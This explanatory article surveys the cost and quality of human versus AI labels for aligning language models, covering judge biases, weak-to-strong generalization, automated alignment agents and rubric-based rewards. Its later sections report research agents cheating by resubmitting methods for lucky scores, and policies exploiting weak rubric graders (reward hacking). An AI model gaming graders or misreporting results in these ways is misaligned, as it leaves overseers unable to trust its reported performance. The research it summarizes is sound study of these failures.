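The human examples came from existing datasets and were priced at $1.30 each. To make synthetic examples, an 8-billion-parameter model played a randomly chosen character and wrote a conversation or a forum post, then wrote two answers or summaries. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared each pair 32 times, with the order shuffled, and the majority decided the label. Each synthetic example cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization. Judging accounted for over 98% of that, so a single vote on a helpfulness pair cost about 0.03 cents.

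| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic examples, helpfulness | Synthetic examples, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 | about 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

They first trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo, Llama and Qwen) to imitate the preferred answers, then trained them on the comparisons with direct preference optimization. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers from human datasets. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer.

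Most of the gains from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that the win rate leveled off, and for Olmo on helpfulness it fell from 88% to 79% when the budget reached $1,000. Over the same range, the share of Olmo's answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that further examples from one small generator and one judge add less and less new information.

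Human data barely improved helpfulness at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarization, human data never matched synthetic data for any of the three models. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Qwen's win rate on summaries fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human examples. It took about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, to recover, and reached only 53% after 12,000.

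Almost every mixture of human and synthetic data did worse than the better of the two sources alone. The researchers spent $13,000 in total and put 95% to 99% of it into human data. A 95% share bought only 9,500 human helpfulness examples, compared with about 64,000 synthetic ones.

The source of the human data mattered as much as its quantity. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three models worse. Data from annotators who compared assistants' answers under explicit guidelines was much more useful.

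These results are stronger evidence about small models than about the largest ones. A better generator or judge might improve the best results possible with synthetic data, and larger models might learn more from the same human examples. The $1.30 is also an estimate, based on an earlier Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 conversations. Those workers were trying to provoke harmful answers, which is different work from choosing between two replies. Prices between $1.00 and $1.60 led to the same conclusions, but labels from specialists could cost far more.

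A model also picked the winner of each test comparison. Two of the researchers checked its judgments on 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. With so few comparisons, an agreement rate of 75% could be off by about 12 points either way. The judge's instructions for summaries may also have favored the synthetic data. Under those instructions, a response was supposed to lose if it repeated text or was longer than the original post, and models trained on human summaries wrote more than twice as many words on average.

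The one-cent cost per example also leaves out earlier human work. Qwen-3-32B is a general-purpose chat model, and developers usually train such models partly on human preference labels. The synthetic labels probably reflect some of that human judgment, which others had already paid for. The study therefore measures what an additional label costs someone who can download a trained judge, but it can't show how good the judge would be if nobody had ever labeled anything.

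### How model judges go wrong

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a model judge as a stand-in for the probability that a person would prefer one answer to another. The judge's random mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but mistakes in a consistent direction don't. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a policy trained on 100,000 of its labels will learn to write long answers more reliably than one trained on 1,000.

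Researchers have found several such biases:

- Position. Lee and colleagues' largest judge chose the same position in 18% of pairs even after they swapped the two answers, and their smallest did so in 56%.
- Length. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of voice assistants, measured a preference for longer answers of 17.3% in model judges and 12.9% in people.
- Self-preference. A judge may favor its own outputs over those of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) considers this bias particularly worrying because it can invalidate an evaluation outright.
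- Appearance. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), earlier experiments found that invented references and rich formatting sway models and people alike.

Newer judges still have these biases, though the biases vary by model. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found all of the first three in recent models that judge both images and text, and length was a bigger problem than position. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favored longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored shorter ones. Claude and GPT-4o marked answers down for padding but still gave credit for completeness, so the choice of judge can affect the results.

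Position bias is easy to correct by asking the AI labeler twice with the answers swapped, which doubles the number of queries. Length bias is harder to correct because a longer answer is sometimes better. People also favor longer answers, so using human labels doesn't solve the problem. In Lee and colleagues' study, policies trained on either AI or human labels wrote longer summaries than the starting model. When the researchers adjusted for length, win rates against the starting model fell from 71% to 59% with AI labels and from 73% to 61% with human labels.

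A developer could also use people to correct the judge, as in Christiano's formula for a cheap predictor, but this would be expensive for comparing chat answers. If a judge disagrees with a person on a quarter of comparisons, and each scores 0 or 1, the judge's root-mean-square error is 0.5, so under Christiano's rule people would check half of the cases. Much of that disagreement would be ordinary difference of opinion, since two people also often disagree.

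Measuring the judge's average error takes far fewer labels. About 1,000 human comparisons, which cost roughly $1,300, are enough to estimate its agreement with people to within three percentage points. This is a better use of a small human budget than pooling the human labels with AI labels, as Banerjee and colleagues did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites recent work on when combining many biased AI labels with a few careful human ones is enough to recover people's preferences.

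### The human work that remains

Each of these methods used human judgments to check the judge, test the trained model, or both:

| Study | Checking the judge | Testing the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* | 438 comparisons that researchers wrote and ranked | About 18,400 crowdworker comparisons |
| Lee and colleagues | 3,000 to 4,000 existing human comparisons per task | About 18,000 ratings |
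| Mu and colleagues | 518 answers labeled by researchers | Three models' answers to 353 prompts |
| Banerjee and colleagues | None for the judge that made the labels | 200 judgments, to check the model that did the testing |

The first two studies used more human judgments for testing than many developers would need, because they were comparing methods. But a developer who changes the principles has to test again, and the judge may be unable to detect the failures that matter. Mu and colleagues, for example, used the same statements in their automatic tests as in the reward, so they added human evaluations to catch mistakes that both might share.

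Writing principles has also become a bigger job. Anthropic's researchers chose the 16 principles of 2022 informally, for research. According to Fortune (2026), the constitution the company published in 2023 was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a long description of the values and behavior Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It lists two lead authors, three other people and "several Claude models", and acknowledges many colleagues and outside reviewers.

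The new document relies on broad principles because, Anthropic argues, models need to apply judgment in situations that rule writers did not foresee. Mu and colleagues had found specific rules more reliable for refusals, where the desired behavior is easy to spell out. Broad principles take less labor to write for each situation, but people have more to check because the judge has more room to interpret them.

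Anthropic still uses human labels, although it describes the training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as aiming for behavior that fits its constitution. ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policies, quotes the system card for another 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.8, as stating that workers on data platforms help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from December 2025, also lists both human annotation and synthetic data among the company's data sources. None of these documents gives the number of labels or hours worked.

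Mu and colleagues' paper, now two years old, appears to be the fullest public account of how OpenAI combines human and AI labels. In that work, people still supplied nearly all the helpfulness comparisons, and OpenAI's researchers wrote the rules and labeled the test cases themselves.

Lee and colleagues made an exception for medicine, law and employment, where a biased AI judge could do serious harm. They thought the standard in such fields should be the preferences of human experts trained to apply strict policies, whose labels are also the most expensive.

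## Few careful labels or many cheap ones

An expert's label can cost thousands of times as much as a model's, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each one. The right choice depends partly on how many labels alignment takes. Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the overoptimization study, raised that question in 2022 and pointed out that the answer also determines what work people have to do.

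If alignment takes many labels, developers have to delegate the labeling. They must choose whom to trust with which task, watch for deliberate errors, check quality, and design instructions and software that prevent mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues did this kind of work when they provided paid training and office hours. If a few labels are enough, people can scrutinize every one, and a developer might even consult the public about each.

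Researchers mostly worry about tasks that are too hard for people to judge, since errors on those tasks teach a model to deceive its evaluators. Hilton shared that worry but thought mundane errors could be just as catastrophic, because a perfect method that people carry out badly may be no better than having none.

### How many labels alignment might take

Hilton gave several reasons to expect few labels to be needed. Larger models learn more from each example, especially after pretraining. Labels may have to be very accurate only in the last few rounds of training. Models might also do most of the reasoning about what is good for people. In the extreme case, a model would learn all about human judgment from unlabeled data, and a tiny amount of human data would then teach it to adopt those judgments as its goal.

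He also gave reasons to expect a large number. Reinforcement learning gets little information from each reward, and a model needs tens or hundreds of millions of samples to learn a simple video game well from scratch. Even an enormous model must need some minimum amount of data. A model that knows exactly how people evaluate it may be more likely to exploit the process. And as models take on harder and more specialized tasks, people may have more to tell them about human preferences.

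One reader replied that developers should aim for at most 100 times as much human data as RLHF uses, then suggested a goal of under a few hundred hours, which the reader thought developers could easily afford. Hilton noticed that these targets were far apart, since RLHF projects were then using thousands of hours and a hundredfold increase would mean hundreds of thousands. He thought developers would probably be willing to spend more than 1% of the total training cost, which would allow an even larger increase if alignment required it.

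At $30 an hour, 300 hours of labor cost $9,000 and 300,000 hours cost $9 million, a little under 1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. The richest developers could pay the $9 million, but 300,000 hours is a year's work for 150 people, so they would have to delegate it.

A few hundred hours of comparisons would be enough only if the model had already learned nearly everything it needed. At 300 bits an hour, in line with Ibarz and colleagues' estimate for game clips, 300 hours provide as much information as about 2,000 words of plain text.

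Another reader objected that labels don't determine how a model will behave in cases nobody labeled. Many policies fit the same labels equally well, and some of them are bad. Hilton had already granted that good data doesn't guarantee good behavior in unfamiliar situations, but he treated that as a separate problem. The problems are hard to separate in practice, because the number of labels a model needs depends on how it generalizes from them.

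Two years later, Shlegeris argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that if larger models learn more from each label in reinforcement learning, the best way to train the first very powerful systems may be with far fewer and much more expensive labels than developers use today. He saw oversight mainly as a question of cost, and he thought people often overlooked this possibility.

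He imagined researchers who can label a few cases themselves, but only with difficulty. Similarly, researchers can find prompts that break a model's safety training, but each prompt takes so long to develop that they can't quickly retest a model after every change.

At the prices in the earlier example, a five-hour check is a better buy only if the model learns more from it than from 200 five-minute checks. Shlegeris did not estimate how many short checks a long one is worth in training, and asked for research on how that number changes as models grow.

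### Strong models trained on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how much a model can learn from poor labels. At OpenAI, they used a small model in place of people who can't reliably judge a more capable system:

1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task.
2. The supervisor labeled new examples, making many mistakes.
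3. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

Their measure, performance gap recovered, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copies its supervisor is also right 60% of the time, so it recovers none of the gap.

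| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels |
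| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the model on the task's text without labels, though most of the gap remained |

The confidence method lets the student's predictions differ from labels that conflict with what it learned in pretraining. It worked best when the student was much larger than its supervisor. With the largest student and the weakest supervisor, it raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

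The third row matters most for human oversight because reward models predict preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to models far more capable than people.

They also found that a large supply of weak labels can do harm. A student with unlimited weak labels would learn to copy its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes. In the preference task, when the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every label once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that the supervisor has to be good enough to begin with and that the student mustn't train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

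Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why people supervising a superhuman model might get worse results than these. Such a model will probably be very good at imitating people, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than these students copied a small model's mistakes. The students' pretraining data also included plenty of human-level work, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work.

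### The budgets at which each mix won

A developer can split its budget between careful and cheap labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested such mixtures on yes-or-no tasks like those of Burns and colleagues. They priced a careful label at $1 and a cheap one at 10 cents, in a fictitious currency. The datasets' correct answers served as careful labels, and a model with half a billion parameters supplied the cheap ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the cheap labels and then on the careful ones.

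This table gives the best mixture for each budget, averaged over three tasks:

| Budget | Careful labels it could buy | Cheap labels it could buy | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 17 | 170 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 65 | 650 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 257 | 2,570 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 1,025 | 10,250 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 4,097 | 40,970 | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 careful ones, so about half the money went to each kind. With $1,025, only about 4% went to cheap labels. In a related test on five tasks, cheap labels alone performed best up to $64, a mixture performed best from $256 to $512, and careful labels alone performed best from $1,024.

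Information theory helps explain the pattern. A yes-or-no label that is right 75% of the time carries about 0.19 bits of information, and one that is right 99% of the time carries about 0.92. A careful label is therefore worth about five cheap ones, so the cheap labels are the better value if they cost a tenth as much. But this assumes random mistakes, and a model's mistakes are usually systematic. Once the student model has learned what it can from the cheap labels, more of them add little, and the next dollar is better spent on careful ones.

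The budgets are measured in careful labels, so they can be converted to dollars. If a careful label costs $500, like the five-hour check, the mixture of careful and cheap labels does best at budgets between about $130,000 and $260,000, and careful labels alone do best from about $510,000. That is a small budget for a large developer, which would buy only careful labels if the results carried over to harder tasks.

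The cheap labels also had a hidden cost, because the small model that supplied them had trained on 8,000 correct labels, nearly twice as many as the largest budget in the table could buy. On a new task, nobody would have those correct labels in advance, though a general-purpose model can now supply labels without them for about a cent each.

Larger models needed fewer careful labels, as Shlegeris had suspected. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, 256 or even 1,024 careful labels didn't reliably elicit the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but they elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o mini to answer questions and doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The tasks also resemble text in the models' pretraining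 data, and none of them tested whether a few labels are enough for 99% reliability.

Another way to spend more on each label is to ask people for their reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when models judge pairs of answers, 20% to 30% of their correct choices come with a flawed critique. Training on preference labels alone rewards these choices too. Wang and colleagues therefore also rewarded the judge for making the same main points as a critique written by a person, which made the judge more accurate.

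Written critiques are expensive, so most of the examples had only a preference label. A second model learned from the examples with critiques to predict this extra reward for the rest. The resulting judge was about as good as one trained with human critiques on every example. As with reward models, the second model had to keep learning as the judge changed.

### Models that design the training

Researchers also spend time working out how to use the labels they have. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for a better way to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods on a set of chat preferences, and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. The agents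 recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents trained without correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on those labels, so the labels still guided the search. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

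In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the broader job of correcting ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, assembled the data, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and then tried again.

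The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each kind of misbehavior. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the training had covered:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They combined these with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only the easiest one.

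The training used no new human labels, and about three quarters of the methods used the target model's own outputs as data. The human work went into defining success. Chen and colleagues chose the ten kinds of misbehavior and selected benchmarks that other researchers had built. For each candidate benchmark, they read about 25 test examples and 25 model responses to check that the answers were right and that the test measured the intended behavior. With four to six safety benchmarks for each kind of misbehavior, that comes to 2,000 to 3,000 items, or about 70 to 100 hours at two minutes each, plus the time spent on benchmarks they rejected.

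To check the results, Chen and colleagues kept the test questions from the agents and withheld one whole benchmark for each kind of misbehavior. The top-ranked method improved the score on the withheld benchmark in all ten cases. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and reduced misbehavior in nearly all audits in which another model invents conversations meant to provoke it.

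Models also did most of the supervision. One read each method's code before it ran and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. Another scanned the records afterward, and the researchers excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The code reviewer was the same model as the agents, so it may have missed the same problems they would.

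The check on general ability was weak. A method failed only if the model became clearly worse at exam questions, math or following instructions. The check used so few test questions that it could miss a drop of 11 points. Instruction following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in the field. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten kinds of misbehavior, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven.

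But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates it because the scores are noisy. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

The comparison also depends on which human ideas you count. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the researchers closed 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. In three of the seven cases, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. In the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to overtake the best human idea.

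The price difference is harder to dismiss. One human idea cost up to $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 8.6 hours cost about $170, not counting the graphics processors. Starting agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, although all the agents had read a survey of earlier human research.

In a separate test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, assembled training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. If efficiency is measured by number of examples, the usual procedure would use tens of millions.

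This is the strongest result so far in favor of a few well-chosen examples, but the agent chose its data by the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, and it covered only the ten kinds of misbehavior. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its later title is more accurate because the method works on failures that people already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues for concern about the rest of alignment research, where people struggle to judge the work. Agents there could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither the agents nor people notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe.

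Wen and colleagues expect the main work of alignment researchers to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. That work will need repeating, because a benchmark stops being useful once it becomes too easy for models, and new kinds of misbehavior need new benchmarks.

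## Expert-written rubrics and practice tasks

Designing tests for models has also become paid work outside alignment research. In the early language-model projects, a person picked the better of two answers, which gave the developer information about that one pair. Developers now also pay doctors, lawyers and bankers to specify what a good answer must contain, so that a program or another model can grade any number of attempts. OpenAI took an early step in this direction when it asked people to judge every line of solutions to math problems.

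### Labels for every step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model for mathematics. In outcome supervision, a program labeled each solution by checking only its final answer against the known one, so no human labeling was needed. In process supervision, a person marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake.

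The process reward model learned to predict the chance that each step was correct, and the researchers multiplied these chances to score a whole solution. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of 0.90. If one of them drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.18.

The researchers then had a model from the GPT-4 family write many solutions to each test problem and kept the one with the highest score. With process supervision, that solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it was correct 72.9% of the time with process supervision and 63.8% with outcome supervision, although the outcome model had about ten times as much training data.

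Labelers marked nearly 1.1 million steps, and the researchers kept about 800,000 of them, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. If each step took 30 seconds, which is only a guess, the labeling took about 9,000 hours.

To get more from each hour of labeling, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labelers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Each therefore contained a mistake the reward model had missed. In a simulation where a large reward model replaced the labelers, a similar selection method was about 2.6 times as efficient as random choice. The robotics researchers who sent people the most uncertain cases got less consistent results, perhaps because they couldn't confirm that the reward model was wrong without human help.

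Later projects have mostly replaced human labelers with models. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model checks each step several times and combines its verdicts. For *PRO-Step* (2026), a model labeled the steps, and the researchers checked 50 solutions by hand and agreed with 84% of its labels.

### Answers that a program can check

When a problem has a known answer, developers can skip the reward model. A program gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known one, or if a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method widely known in January 2025 when it released DeepSeek-R1, a model trained this way to reason through mathematics and coding problems.

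Someone still has to write each problem and its answer or tests, but only once. A program can then grade every attempt the current policy makes, so developers can get as many on-policy labels as their compute allows. The program can still reward bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes adding programmed checks on the form of each step, which would need no step labels.

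However, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that the method is useful only where a verifiable correct answer exists, and most work has none. A program can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have responded by paying professionals to create one, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine.

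### Grading with a checklist

A rubric turns a judgment of quality into a list of statements that a grader can mark true or false. Each statement has a weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on the following reward:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a person asks a chatbot about sudden chest pain. The criteria and verdicts here are invented, and the weights are those that Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential, important and optional criteria and to mistakes that an answer should avoid:

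| Criterion | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call emergency services | 1.0 | Yes |
| Asks which medicines the person takes | 0.7 | Yes |
| Mentions less serious causes of chest pain | 0.3 | No |
| Avoids false reassurance | 0.9 | Yes |

The reward is 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. With a single criterion, such as "the answer is 14", the formula gives the same result as a verifiable reward. A grader can instead read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall in Gunjal and colleagues' tests.

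Each prompt has its own rubric, whereas Mu and colleagues applied a small set of shared rules to OpenAI's safety prompts. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using one generic list for every prompt, but the model did worse because the list missed what individual questions required.

### How long a rubric takes to write

For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics for clinical documentation, or 17.7 minutes per rubric. At $100 an hour, each rubric would cost about $29.50. Each task in *ProfBench* (2025), which covers several professions, took an expert 10 to 20 hours. The expert wrote the prompt and 15 to 60 criteria, then graded models' responses. Reviewers still marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

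When experts write rubrics carefully, they mostly accept one another's criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), a set of rubrics for finance and law, a second expert read each rubric and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

Models can draft rubrics. In the clinical study, a model-written rubric cost 2 cents, and later experiments ranked the systems similarly with model-written and expert-written rubrics. But drafts usually need correcting. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of how well AI agents use PowerPoint, took about 150 hours of human work even though models had drafted its rubrics. For *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts reviewed 32,274 criteria for office tasks and recommended 3,842 changes, about one for every eight criteria.

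### HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 to test how models handle 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote its 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. If they wrote each rubric as quickly as the clinicians in the 2026 study did, the writing alone would have taken about 1,500 hours.

A model does the grading, so OpenAI also had to check the grader. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that physicians supplied 60,896 grades for this check, which would take about 1,000 hours at a minute each. OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 against the physicians on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognizing criteria an answer meets and criteria it doesn't. A repeat on a sample of the same grades gave 0.707.

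Physicians don't agree with one another much more than model graders agree with them. On 52 HealthBench cases, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found agreement scores of about 0.67 between model graders and physicians and 0.73 among physicians. On its own Japanese rubrics, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's models and others on longer tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or building a sales forecast. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, and each went through about five human reviews before the set was final.

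The main grading method had experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, instead of scoring it with a rubric. The researchers chose this method because such work is hard to grade automatically and people also care about its structure, style and appearance. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, each comparison took over an hour. The researchers collected nine comparisons per task for each model, so testing one model took 1,980 comparisons and well over 2,000 hours of expert time. They also trained a model to do the comparing, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They still recommended human graders.

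Their figures also show what checking costs when people use a model's work. Professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do one of the released tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's version. This supports Leike and colleagues' assumption that evaluating is easier than doing, but the saving was small. GPT-5 finished its version 90 times as fast as a person, and its version beat the professional's 39% of the time. If a professional reviews the model's attempt and redoes the task whenever it loses, the expected time is

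109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 = 355 minutes

With the model's working time included, that saves about 11%. Even a model that always won would save at most 73%, unless reviewing also became faster.

### Training on rubrics

OpenAI built HealthBench and GDPval as evaluations, to measure models and not to train them. Gunjal and colleagues turned part of HealthBench into training material. They set aside 1,000 conversations as a test and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 3,500 others, using different rewards:

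| Reward during training | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| Grader's overall rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model that had seen a good answer wrote rubrics that worked about as well as the physicians'. Experts might therefore only need to write the answer and let a model derive the criteria. But GPT-4o mini graded the responses in both training and testing, so a policy that learned to exploit it would also have scored well on the test.

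Developers can also combine verifiable rewards for questions with one right answer with rubrics for open-ended ones. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which the combination did better than either alone.

### Simulated workplaces

A task such as preparing a company's budget takes many steps and requires files and software, which an RL environment provides. The model receives a task, opens documents, sends messages or edits spreadsheets, and hands in a result. A program or a grading model scores the result, and the environment resets for the next attempt. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people who build or use such environments and found that those for mathematics and coding came first, while those for office work are now growing quickly.

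Professionals build the simulated companies by acting out their own jobs. Contractors for the data company Mercor told the Verge that each team of lawyers, consultants or bankers got email accounts, calendars and a chat application. The team then produced a hundred or more documents about, for example, a fictional mining company considering a move into data centers. A second team used the documents to write tasks that models failed, along with rubrics and ideal answers.

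Grading an ideal answer can also reveal a bad rubric. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), experts graded their own ideal answers against the rubrics they had written, which averaged about four criteria per task.

### Five cents an attempt

The economic case for this work depends on reuse. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that AI developers buy simulated websites once, often for about $20,000 each, and use them again for later models.

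If an expert spends five hours writing a task and its rubric at $100 an hour, the task costs $500. Over 10,000 graded attempts, that is 5 cents per attempt, and a grading model might add another cent. Having an expert spend an hour judging each attempt instead would cost $1 million.

Ten thousand attempts is a lot for one task, though. Gunjal and colleagues had the policy write 16 answers each time a prompt came up in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, went through their prompts five times. Sixteen answers on each of five passes would make 80 attempts per prompt, so a developer would need 125 runs of that size to reach 10,000.

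| Graded attempts | Expert cost per attempt |
|---|---|
| 80 | $6.25 |
| 1,000 | $0.50 |
| 10,000 | $0.05 |

Even at 80 attempts, the rubric costs a sixteenth as much as having an expert judge each one. It pays for itself after five.

For long tasks, computing may cost more than the expert. If each attempt used $1 of computing, 10,000 attempts would cost $10,000, and the expert's $500 would be less than 5% of the total. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that AI developers will come to prefer a few carefully made tasks to many cheap ones. The company sells such tasks, so it has a commercial interest in that prediction, but saving $400 on a task makes little sense if a flaw wastes $10,000 of computing.

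### Answers that satisfy only the grader

The 5-cent figure depends on the rubric still measuring quality on the last attempt. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training models on medical and science rubrics with either a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used the verdicts of three leading models as a reference, since these matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another.

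As training went on, they looked at the criteria that the grader had just started to mark as met, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of the new credits that all three reference models reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the answers didn't meet most of the newly credited criteria, according to the reference models. With the stronger grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% without rising. A typical mistake was to credit an answer that met only half of a criterion, such as one that gave a drug's dose but left out the required warning about overdose.

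The damage also showed up on HealthBench, where the medical model trained with the weak grader improved at first, then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the stronger grader kept improving. Gunjal and colleagues had used the same weak grader, so part of the improvement they measured may have come from their model exploiting it.

Even with the stronger grader, training produced a medical model whose answers were more complete than the original model's but longer, less relevant and less accurate. The three reference models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues pointed out that it is much harder to list all the ways an answer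 can mislead than to list what it should mention. Their evidence comes from models judging models, with one training run per setup.

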